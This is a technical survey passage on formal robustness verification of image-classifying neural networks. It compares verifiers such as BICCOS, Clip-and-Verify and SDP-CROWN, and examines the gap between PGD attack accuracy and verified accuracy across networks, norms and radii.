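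BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025), derives its cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved during its search. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If a₁ and a₃ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this is the cut a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

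This cut is useless in the rest of the same search, because every remaining case already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on. BICCOS therefore tries to repeat the proof with fewer conditions. If the proof needs only the condition that neuron 3 is off, the cut becomes a₃ = 1 and rules out half of every case that has not yet split neuron 3. BICCOS also begins with several short searches that split different neurons, since a cut from one search can help in another. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark with much larger networks, GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN each verified 119 images, and BICCOS verified 125.

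The latest of the four methods tightens the ranges of neurons' inputs. α,β-CROWN normally computes these ranges once, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditions of each case to update them with little computation. Suppose this time that 1 + x + y is the input of a later neuron. Its range over the whole square is −1 to 3, so the neuron is unstable. Under the condition 2x + y ≥ 0, the same calculation with β = ½ gives the input a lower bound of ½, so the neuron is always on in this case and needs no relaxation.

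Clip-and-Verify calls this complete clipping. A quicker version, relaxed clipping, only shrinks the box of allowed inputs. Since y is at most 1, the condition forces x to be at least −½, which raises the lower end of the range from −1 to −½, but the neuron stays unstable. In one test, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that stopped after ten iterations.

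### The series in numbers

The β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS columns below come from Zhou, Brix and colleagues, who reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on their own machine. The last two columns come from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who reran BICCOS. Figures are percentages of test images, except the average gap, which is in percentage points. In the SDP-FO column, the number in brackets is the PGD accuracy that Dathathri and colleagues measured.

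| Network | PGD | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS, rerun | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 76.5 | – | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 2/255 | 50.0 | – | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 2/255 | 49.5 | – | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 (53.0) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
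| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4, 2/255 | 57.5 | 47.8 (55.6) | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 65.0 | 32.8 (64.0) | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4, 2/255 | 63.5 | 46.0 (62.0) | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Average gap | | – | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Time limit | | up to about 3 hours | 200 s | 200 s | 200 s | 200 s for CNN-B-Adv | 200 s for CNN-B-Adv |
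| Hardware | | P100 GPU | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | GPU | GPU |

The MNIST row has no SDP-FO figure because Dathathri and colleagues tested that network at radius 0.1, while the later papers used 0.3. At radius 0.1, PGD accuracy was 95.2% and verified accuracy was 87.8%.

The PGD figures changed once, between the 2020 results and the later papers. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks in both sets of results, PGD accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. A stronger attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images, so the increase must come from different images or a weaker attack. Different images are more likely, because the 2020 results cover 500 images and the later figures are all multiples of half a point, which fits a sample of 200. The SDP-FO column is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

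The two most recent papers report identical PGD figures for all seven networks. The attack may have been rerun or the figures copied, but either way no stronger attack has lowered them, so the gap still includes any inputs with counterexamples that PGD missed.

This is not a concern for one network. A basic version of BICCOS verified 76.5% of images for the MNIST network, which equals its PGD accuracy. Robust accuracy on those images is therefore exactly 76.5%, and PGD succeeded on every image that could be attacked. The automatic configuration in the table verified one percentage point less.

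### When a narrower gap does mean a better verifier

If the network, radius, images and attack stay the same, A and R are fixed and a new verifier can change only V. Provided the verifier is sound, any fall in the gap is a fall in R − V. The first three results from Zhou, Brix and colleagues meet these conditions and also share a machine and a time limit. The average gap falls from 7.9 points with β-CROWN to 5.5 with GCP-CROWN and 3.0 with BICCOS, which is good evidence that the verifiers improved. Verified accuracy alone would show the same improvement, but the PGD figure adds an upper limit on how much further verified accuracy could rise.

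Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, even on the same networks. BICCOS verified 54.5% of images for CNN-B-Adv in its own paper and 51.0% in the rerun by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, a difference of seven images if the sample is 200. Three of the four BICCOS authors are in that group, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause. The configuration may explain part of the difference, since simpler versions of BICCOS verified 52.0% and 52.5% in the original experiments.

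In the rerun, adding Clip-and-Verify to BICCOS gained half a point (one image) on this network, while adding it to β-CROWN gained two points. A plot of only the best result from each paper would show the average gap widening from 3.0 points for BICCOS to 3.6 for Clip-and-Verify, even though Clip-and-Verify matched or beat BICCOS on every network when both ran under the same conditions.

### Hardware, tuning and the room left

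Between SDP-FO and the later columns, the GPU changed from a P100 to an H100, several generations newer. Faster hardware cannot account for the whole improvement, because Wang and colleagues reported their thousandfold saving in time in 2021, before the H100 existed. Faster hardware also helps branch and bound little when it has to split every case. Each additional neuron then doubles the work, so a machine ten times faster can handle only about three more neurons in the same time.

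The number of cases a verifier examines is a measure that depends less on hardware. For images that needed branching on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, Zhou, Brix and colleagues report averages of about 63,800 cases for β-CROWN, 28,600 for GCP-CROWN and 9,900 for BICCOS. This measure can also mislead. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average rose from about 1,600 with β-CROWN to 10,100 with BICCOS, perhaps because BICCOS also solved harder images, which count towards its average.

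Another problem with reusing the same networks is that researchers can choose settings that suit those networks. BICCOS automatically chooses which components to use based on the size of the network and the problem. Huan Zhang is also an author of all four papers in the α,β-CROWN sequence, so the same group has had years to learn how these networks behave. The choice of network can greatly affect how verifiers compare. Venus2, from a different group, verified 47.5% of images on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, compared with 45.5% for β-CROWN, but only 35.5% on the MNIST version, compared with 71.0% for β-CROWN.

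Some evidence suggests that the improvements do not come only from tuning. In the experiments of Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, moving from β-CROWN to Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS closed a quarter of the gap on CNN-B-Adv, from 18.0 points to 13.5. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same change raised the number of verified images from 119 to 131 out of a possible 168, which also closes about a quarter of the gap. This is only a partial check, because the CIFAR-100 networks come from the annual verifier competition and are familiar to the same researchers. A better test would use networks that nobody had seen while developing the verifier.

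The room for further improvement in this series is also shrinking. With BICCOS, the gap on both CNN-A-Adv networks and on CNN-A-Adv-4 is one point, or two images out of 200, so a perfect verifier would score barely higher on them than a slightly improved one. CNN-B-Adv accounts for half of the remaining gap across the seven networks, and the average now depends mainly on that network. In the Clip-and-Verify results, 27 of its 200 images remain unresolved.

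## New verifiers for Euclidean perturbations

The results in the series above all concern ℓ∞ perturbations. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the same verifiers can do much worse. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN leaves a gap of 4.5 points at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and 51 points at ℓ2 radius 32/255, even though PGD breaks fewer images at the ℓ2 radius. Two recent verifiers, SDP-CROWN and affine-image SDP-CROWN, reduce this gap by tracking the shape of the allowed set more accurately.

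### A ball inside a box

Bound propagation relaxes each ReLU over an interval of its own input. The intervals of n neurons together form an n-dimensional box, which suits ℓ∞ because the allowed set is then a box too. Under ℓ2 the allowed set is a ball. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ reaches ρ in every coordinate, so its corners lie at a distance of

√(ρ² + ρ² + … + ρ²) = √n · ρ

from the centre. In two dimensions that is 1.41 times the radius of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is about 55 times.

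Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the cost with two neurons whose inputs satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Suppose that the margin is

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, this equals

m = 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2.

A linear lower bound can keep the first two terms and replace the last one with its largest possible value. Bound propagation subtracts 1 because |x₁| + |x₂| can reach 2 over the box. Over the disc, the sum is at most √2, so subtracting 0.71 is enough. The first two terms are at least 0.79 on the disc. The bound is about −0.21 using the box, which is inconclusive, and 0.09 using the disc, which is the true minimum.

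With n neurons, the sum of the |xᵢ| can reach nρ over the box but only √n · ρ over the ball, so the amount subtracted shrinks by a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, and that the improvement in this case is at most a factor of √n. For deeper networks they rely on experiments.

SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN and uses a semidefinite relaxation of the ball to improve the constant term. It adds one tuned parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite verifier needs n² parameters for a layer of n neurons. SDP-CROWN therefore runs on networks far too large for the full method.

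### Following the ball through the layers

The verifier needs a set like this at every layer. A weight matrix W stretches any vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, so it maps a ball of radius ρ into a ball of radius ‖W‖₂ρ. A ReLU never moves two points further apart, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its outputs can change per unit of change in the input. *LiST* (2026) describes this product as the typical way to control the constant.

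The product can also serve as a verifier. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L and the margin on the original image is m, no change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a certificate therefore takes only one run of the network. However, the product can be very loose, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input in the worst direction. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed constants that hold only near a given MNIST image and certified an average radius 6.14 times the radius from a trivial bound.

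A ball is often the wrong shape as well. Most weight matrices stretch some directions more than others, which turns a ball into a long, tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN can use an ellipsoid with a different width for each neuron, but it cannot tilt it. Take two neurons with inputs

z₁ = 0.55x₁ + 0.45x₂ and z₂ = 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₂,

where x lies in the unit disc. The neurons are close to being duplicates. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with a half-length of 1 and a half-width of 0.1. The untilted ellipse that SDP-CROWN draws around it is the whole unit circle, ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The two inputs never differ by more than 0.14, but the circle allows a difference of 1.41, and adding the neurons' intervals does not rule this out. A margin that subtracts one neuron from the other, like the earlier one with cancelling neurons, would get a very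 poor bound.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by keeping the description z = Wx + b, where x is in the previous layer's set. In the example, this gives exactly the thin ellipse. The description is exact for the first layer of any network, and in later layers its only error comes from the previous layer's set.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. The semidefinite relaxation requires that no eigenvalue of a large matrix M, built from W, exceeds some number σ. SDP-CROWN used the spectral norm to guarantee this, which discards the information about directions. The new method uses another guarantee: no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest value, over all rows i, of

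Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i,

for any positive weights l, which the verifier tunes. In a convolutional layer only nearby inputs interact, so most entries of M are zero and a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

The new method also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, which SDP-CROWN took unchanged from α-CROWN. The experiments use the affine image only on the first layer, and only for networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. On the other networks, the ball is already nearly tight, and the improvement comes from tuning the slopes.

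### Results with a 150-second limit

Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on fourteen networks, alone and with branch and bound. The first nine networks in the table were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, and the last five were not. The L column gives the product of the layer norms. All other figures are percentages of test images. The branch and bound verifiers had 150 seconds per image. The table leaves out BICCOS because its results were always within 1.5 points of β-CROWN's.

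| Network and ℓ2 radius | L | PGD | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 0.98 | 50.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 29 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 1.14 | 84.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 1.21 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 0.99 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 |
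| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 1.53 | 59.5 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 1.06 | 47 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 1.52 | 52.5 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 0.79 | 50 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 5.13 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98 | 3 | 29.5 | 0 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
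| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 32/255 | 446 | 53 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

On CNN-A-Adv, verified accuracy ranges from 0.5% with α-CROWN to 49% with the new method and branch and bound, so the gap on the same network at the same radius ranges from 63 points to 14.5. The 49% result shows that at least 36.5 points of β-CROWN's 51-point gap are robust images that β-CROWN could not prove robust. The status of the other 14.5 points is unknown. The new method averaged 49 seconds per image, compared with 122 for β-CROWN.

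Branch and bound does not make up for a badly shaped set. Multiplying the layer norms takes about a second at most, yet it verified more images than β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants. The ranking of verifiers varies by network, though, and β-CROWN beat SDP-CROWN on the MLP, which is the smallest network, and on CNN-A-Adv.

PGD is the only attack in either paper, and one of its figures appears to conflict with a verified result. For the MLP, Chiu and colleagues reported a PGD accuracy of 54% in 2025, and the 2026 figure is 50.5%. In the 2025 experiments, a full semidefinite verifier, BM-Full, verified 53% of the images. The 53% and the 50.5% cannot both be right if they refer to the same network and images, and they probably do, because the scores for SDP-CROWN and for the product of norms are identical in the two papers. Possible causes include numerical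 error in the semidefinite solver and a mistake in one of the PGD figures. The 2.5-point discrepancy is larger than the one-point gap that the newest verifier leaves on this network.

### One pair of networks, several size trends

We can use two of the MNIST networks to examine how the gap changes with size. ConvSmall has about 166,000 parameters and 5,598 neurons, counting the input pixels. ConvLarge has nearly 2 million parameters and 48,858 neurons. Both had the same kind of training and were evaluated at a radius of 0.3. Their Lipschitz products are similar, and their PGD accuracies differ by half a point.

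| Verifier | Gap on ConvSmall | Gap on ConvLarge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 84.5 | 84 | −0.5 |
| β-CROWN | 68 | 84 | +16 |
| Product of norms | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| SDP-CROWN | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Affine-image, branch and bound | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

The newest verifier shows that robust accuracy is similar for the two networks, at 84.5% for ConvSmall and between 82.5% and 84% for ConvLarge. The 16-point increase in β-CROWN's gap is therefore almost entirely due to β-CROWN, but someone who had only its results might conclude that larger networks are much harder to verify, or even much less robust. The increase may also understate how much worse β-CROWN performs on the larger network, because it verified no images on ConvLarge and could not have done worse. α-CROWN verified no images on either network, and its gap shrinks slightly as the network grows.

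The time limit is unlikely to explain much of β-CROWN's failure. In the 2025 experiments, it verified 16% of images for ConvSmall and none for ConvLarge with 300 seconds per image on an older GPU. Those experiments used the first 200 test images, and the 2026 figures are all multiples of half a point, so the 1.5-point increases for the two newer verifiers are probably three images each, which is too few to establish a trend.

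This comparison is weak evidence about larger or less specialised networks. The two MNIST networks differ in depth as well as width, and their small Lipschitz constants keep the ball from growing much as it passes through the layers. The CIFAR-10 versions of ConvSmall and ConvLarge cannot be compared in the same way because their radii differ. ConvLarge for CIFAR-10 is the largest network in either paper, with 2.47 million parameters. The five networks without Lipschitz training all have the same four-layer design and fewer than 10,000 neurons, so there is no evidence yet of how the newest verifier's gap changes with network size without such training.

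### The effect of a small Lipschitz constant

Chiu and colleagues produced each of the first nine networks in two stages so that verification under ℓ2 would give non-trivial results. They trained a network normally, then trained a new copy from scratch to reproduce the original's outputs while penalising large spectral norms.

The average gaps show how much each verifier depends on this training:

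| Verifier | Nine networks with small L | Five networks with large L |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 16.0 | 77.7 |
| β-CROWN | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| SDP-CROWN | 7.7 | 51.1 |
| Affine-image, branch and bound | 1.2 | 10.6 |

The product of norms fails completely on the second group because its bound on how far the margin can fall is too loose. The bound is about √2 × 0.99 × 0.094 = 0.13 for CNN-A at radius 24/255, but about 112 for CNN-A-Adv, which has the same layers, at 32/255. SDP-CROWN has a milder version of this problem, because its ellipsoids also grow too large in the directions that a layer barely stretches.

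The two groups differ in their radii and mix of datasets, so their averages are only roughly comparable. ConvSmall and CNN-small ADV on MNIST have identical layers, which allows a closer comparison. SDP-CROWN leaves a gap of 3 points on ConvSmall at radius 0.3 and 65.5 points on CNN-small ADV at the smaller radius of 0.25. The newest verifier leaves gaps of 0 points on ConvSmall and 2 points on CNN-small ADV.

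CNN-small ADV is provably more robust than ConvSmall at radius 0.25, even though its wider gap makes it look worse. The newest verifier gives it a verified accuracy of 96.5% at that radius. ConvSmall classifies only 87.5% of unaltered digits correctly, so its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that at any radius. The older verifiers' results were too weak to show this, since SDP-CROWN verified only 33% of images for CNN-small ADV and β-CROWN only 2.5%.

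### How the bounds separate as the radius grows

In the example with margin 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), replacing the unit disc with a disc of radius ρ gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.71ρ from the box and 1.5 − 1.41ρ from the ball. The box bound proves robustness up to a radius of 0.88, and the ball bound up to 1.06, where the first real counterexample appears.

Both papers plot this effect for real networks. For each radius, Chiu and colleagues averaged the lower bounds over ten correctly classified images and the nine wrong classes, and compared them with the lowest margins that PGD found. As the radius grew, the α-CROWN bound quickly dropped far below the PGD margins, especially on the CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge. The product-of-norms bound stayed closer to them, and the SDP-CROWN bound was the closest.

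The 2026 plots use twenty images per network. On networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method is only slightly better than SDP-CROWN. On the others, all the methods are fairly close at small radii, but α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN deteriorate much faster as the radius grows. Chiu and colleagues tested the parts of the new method separately. Tuning the slopes improved the bound, adding the affine image improved it further, and tuning the weights l gave the best result. These tests are better evidence for the affine image than the table of verified accuracies, where the slopes and the affine image change together.

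These plots do not give gaps directly. A verifier proves an image robust only if the bound is positive for all nine wrong classes, but an average can be positive even when some bounds are negative. The radius at which an average curve reaches zero is also not necessarily the average radius the method can certify.

Part of the separation may also come from the attacks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the distance between certificates and attacks grew with the radius for Lipschitz-constrained networks that label every pixel of an image. It attributes the growth partly to certificates that are tight only at small radii and partly to attacks that may miss the worst case. That experiment kept the best of three attacks for each image. The PGD lines in the two SDP-CROWN papers come from a single attack, so they could lie further above the true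 minimum margin.

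## Verifiers compared across network sizes and perturbation radii

Most of the experiments so far compare a new verifier with a few earlier ones, on networks that its developers chose. For their survey, Li and colleagues instead ran 17 verifiers on the same networks and images with the same time limit. The benchmark's website gives the full results under the heading *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*. The 17 do not include β-CROWN or its successors, so the results describe an earlier stage of the field.

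### The set-up

Li and colleagues used seven architectures each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranging from a fully connected network with 50 neurons to a convolutional network with 176,138 neurons for MNIST and 229,898 for CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture in five ways: ordinary training, adversarial training at two radii, and a form of certified training called CROWN-IBP at the same two radii. They tested the ordinarily trained networks at a radius of 0.02 on MNIST and 0.5/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested the others at the radius used in training, which was 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

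All results for a dataset come from the same 100 test images, so one percentage point is one image. Each verifier had 60 seconds per image, and the attack was PGD with 100 steps.

The PGD figures have an unexplained inconsistency. For the largest CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training at 2/255, the website lists a PGD accuracy of 76.41% on the full test set but 62% on the 100 images. The network classified 81 of the 100 images correctly, and PGD broke 19 of those. At the rate for the full test set, it would have broken about seven. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two attacks may not have been identical.

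An attempt to repeat the benchmark did not settle such questions. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) describes outdated dependencies, version conflicts and driver problems when running VeriGauge, the benchmark's own software. Only some of the experiments ran, and the results had slight discrepancies.

### The gap at three network sizes

The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, on networks without certified training. The verifiers are interval bounds, CROWN, the semidefinite verifier SDPVerify, and an exact verifier that uses the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. The middle network has the same layers as ConvSmall in the previous section, and the largest is a double-sized version of ConvLarge. The networks had ordinary training at the smallest radius for each dataset and adversarial training at the others.

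| Network | Verifier | MNIST 0.02 | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 0.5/255 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 50 neurons | Interval | 77 | 71 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 22 |
| | CROWN | 1 | 24 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| | Semidefinite | 80 | 71 | 19 | 40 | 36 | 22 |
| | Exact | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle, about 5,000 to 6,000 neurons | Interval | 92 | 94 | 81 | 51 | 43 | 34 |
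| | CROWN | 3 | 62 | 81 | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| | Semidefinite | 92 | 94 | 81 | 51 | 43 | 34 |
| | Exact | 48 | 94 | 81 | 28 | 43 | 34 |
| Largest, about 200,000 neurons | All four | 97 | 97 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 41 |

None of the four verifiers proved any image robust on the largest network, so the gap there equals the PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this gap falls from 76 to 41 points as the radius grows, because the networks tested at larger radii have lower PGD accuracy. Someone who saw only the gap might think verification worked best at 8/255.

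The exact verifier's 13-point gap on the smallest network, at MNIST radius 0.3, comes instead from 13 images, out of 100, for which PGD missed a counterexample. The verifier had no timeouts. It averaged 0.63 seconds per image on the 75 images that the network classifies correctly, and a single 60-second timeout would have raised that average to at least 0.8 seconds. It proved 6 images robust, as did AI², another complete verifier, which also had no timeouts. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore 6%. CROWN has a 19-point gap on the same network, but only 6 of those points are robust images that it failed to verify.

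CROWN-IBP training changes the picture considerably:

| Network | Verifier | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Interval | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | CROWN | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | Semidefinite | 69 | 26 | 35 | 28 |
| | Exact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | Interval | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | CROWN | 2 | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| | Semidefinite | 95 | 90 | 49 | 34 |
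| | Exact | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest | Interval | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| | Other three | 99 | 94 | 54 | 31 |

Interval bounds proved almost nothing in the first table, but here they leave a gap of at most nine points, even on the largest network. They also far outperform CROWN on the middle network at MNIST radius 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that a network with certified training needs a verifier that matches its training.

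### Loose bounds and unfinished runs

A verified accuracy of zero can mean that the bounds were too loose or that the verifier did not finish. Running times help distinguish the two. Interval bounds took about 0.01 seconds per image on the largest networks, so they failed without certified training because they were too loose. The semidefinite verifier used its full 60 seconds on every network, including those with 50 neurons, so its gaps don't show how tight its bounds would be if it finished. The semidefinite verifier of Dathathri and colleagues did much better on larger networks, but with far more time.

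The exact verifier timed out on many images for the middle network at MNIST radius 0.02. It proved 44 images robust in an average of 54 seconds, while AI² proved 89 in an average of eight seconds. At least 45 points of the exact verifier's 48-point gap therefore come from robust images that it did not have time to prove.

CROWN's failures on larger networks may come from a lack of memory. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5/255, it took 0.32 seconds per image on a version of ConvLarge with half as many neurons, but the full 60 seconds on ConvLarge itself. Longer computation alone probably doesn't explain such a large jump. The results do not list memory failures separately, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

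The results show that loose bounds are not the main reason for CROWN's reported gap of 49 points on ConvLarge. Wong and Kolter's bound verified 45% of images on the same network, where PGD accuracy was 49%, and took 0.1 seconds per image. CROWN verified at least as many images as that bound on every network where it ran properly, so it would probably have left a gap of four points or less on ConvLarge if it had run properly there.

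### Depth and width

The seven architectures differ in several ways at once, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the effects of depth and width. The step from half-sized ConvLarge to ConvLarge comes closest to changing width alone, doubling the number of neurons but also adding one fully connected layer. The step from ConvSmall to half-sized ConvLarge adds two convolutional layers and multiplies the number of neurons by about five.

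Wong and Kolter's bound is useful for this comparison because it averaged at most 0.15 seconds per image on these networks, so timeouts played no part. Its gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Test | ConvSmall, 4 layers | Half-sized ConvLarge, 6 layers | ConvLarge, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.02, ordinary training | 20 | 67 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 0.5/255, ordinary training | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, adversarial training | 10 | 38 | 36 |

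The gap grew in all three tests when the network gained two convolutional layers, but in only one when its width doubled. In the second row, the last step narrowed the gap because PGD accuracy fell from 61% to 49%, while verified accuracy fell only from 49% to 45%.

Another comparison suggests that depth matters. At MNIST radius 0.02, CROWN took 0.03 seconds per image on a fully connected network with eight layers and 7,178 neurons. It verified none of the images, although PGD accuracy was 85%. On half-sized ConvLarge, which has six layers and more than three times as many neurons, CROWN verified 90% of images, and PGD accuracy was 95%. However, the fully connected network also has more than eight times as many parameters, and each of its neurons combines many more inputs.

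Deeper networks are likely to be harder to verify because each layer's relaxation starts from the ranges computed for the previous layer, so looseness accumulates. Li and colleagues write that linear relaxations cannot certify nontrivial robustness for networks with more than about ten layers.

### How the gap changes with the radius

The benchmark uses different networks at different radii, so its columns do not show how the gap changes with the radius for any one network. By definition, the gap is zero at radius zero, because the only allowed input is the original image and attack accuracy, robust accuracy and verified accuracy all equal the accuracy on unaltered images.

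As the radius grows, more neurons become unstable and the bounds loosen, so verified accuracy usually starts to fall before attack accuracy does, and the gap widens. The gap narrows when attack accuracy starts to fall faster than verified accuracy. Once the attack succeeds on every image, attack accuracy is zero and verified accuracy cannot be higher, so the gap is zero again.

To put this in symbols, let v be the largest radius at which the verifier can prove a given image robust, and let a be the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. A proof at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at all larger ones. The image is therefore unresolved when

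v < ε < a,

and the gap at radius ε is the share of images for which this holds. Suppose a test set has four images, with v equal to 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, and a equal to 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12.

| Radius ε | Attack accuracy | Verified accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 25% | 75 |
| 0.07 | 75% | 0% | 75 |
| 0.09 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
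| 0.13 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is 50 points at perturbation radii of both 0.025 and 0.09, although the verifier proves half the images robust at the smaller radius and none at the larger. A gap of zero can mean that the verifier proved every image robust or that the attack succeeded on every image.

One way to avoid depending on a single radius is to measure the whole area under the gap curve. Each image adds to the gap over a stretch of length a − v, so with the gap written as a fraction,

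area under the gap curve = average of a − average of v.

In the example this is 0.0875 − 0.03 = 0.0575.

Li and colleagues measured both averages by binary search, with 120 seconds per image. The results for CROWN on the three MNIST versions of the middle network look very different from its gaps at a single radius:

| Training | Test radius | Gap at that radius | Average radius proved by CROWN | Average radius at which PGD succeeded | Ratio |
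|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.073 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 0.1 | 62 | 0.086 | 0.163 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial, 0.3 | 0.3 | 81 | 0.174 | 0.308 | 1.8 |

The gap at the test radius rises from 3 to 81 points, but PGD's average radius stays a little under twice CROWN's. The gap grew because the test radius went from about half of CROWN's average radius to well above it, not because CROWN became much worse relative to the attack. On the third network, CROWN proved no images robust at 0.3, yet it proved robustness up to 0.174 on average.

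Average radii can also be misleading if the search for them runs out of time. For the ordinary version of this network, AI² proved 89% of images robust at radius 0.02, so its average radius must be at least 0.89 × 0.02, or about 0.018, but the published figure is 0.000. The binary search starts at 0.25, and AI² probably used up its 120 seconds there before it could try a smaller radius.

### A critical radius for each image

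Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated each correctly classified image's critical radius ε*, the largest radius at which the network is robust for that image. The distribution of these values gives robust accuracy at every radius, since an image is robust at ε exactly when its critical radius is at least ε.

The experiment used a complete verifier and a list of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. For each image, the search tests two radii at the same time. If the verifier proves robustness at the larger radius or finds a counterexample at the smaller one, the other test is unnecessary. The search then continues in the remaining range. Compared with testing one radius at a time, this reduced the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, although total processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds.

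The first experiments covered twelve fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. The search usually narrowed the critical radius to between two neighbouring values on the list. In 61 of 2,301 cases, timeouts, memory failures or other errors left a wider range.

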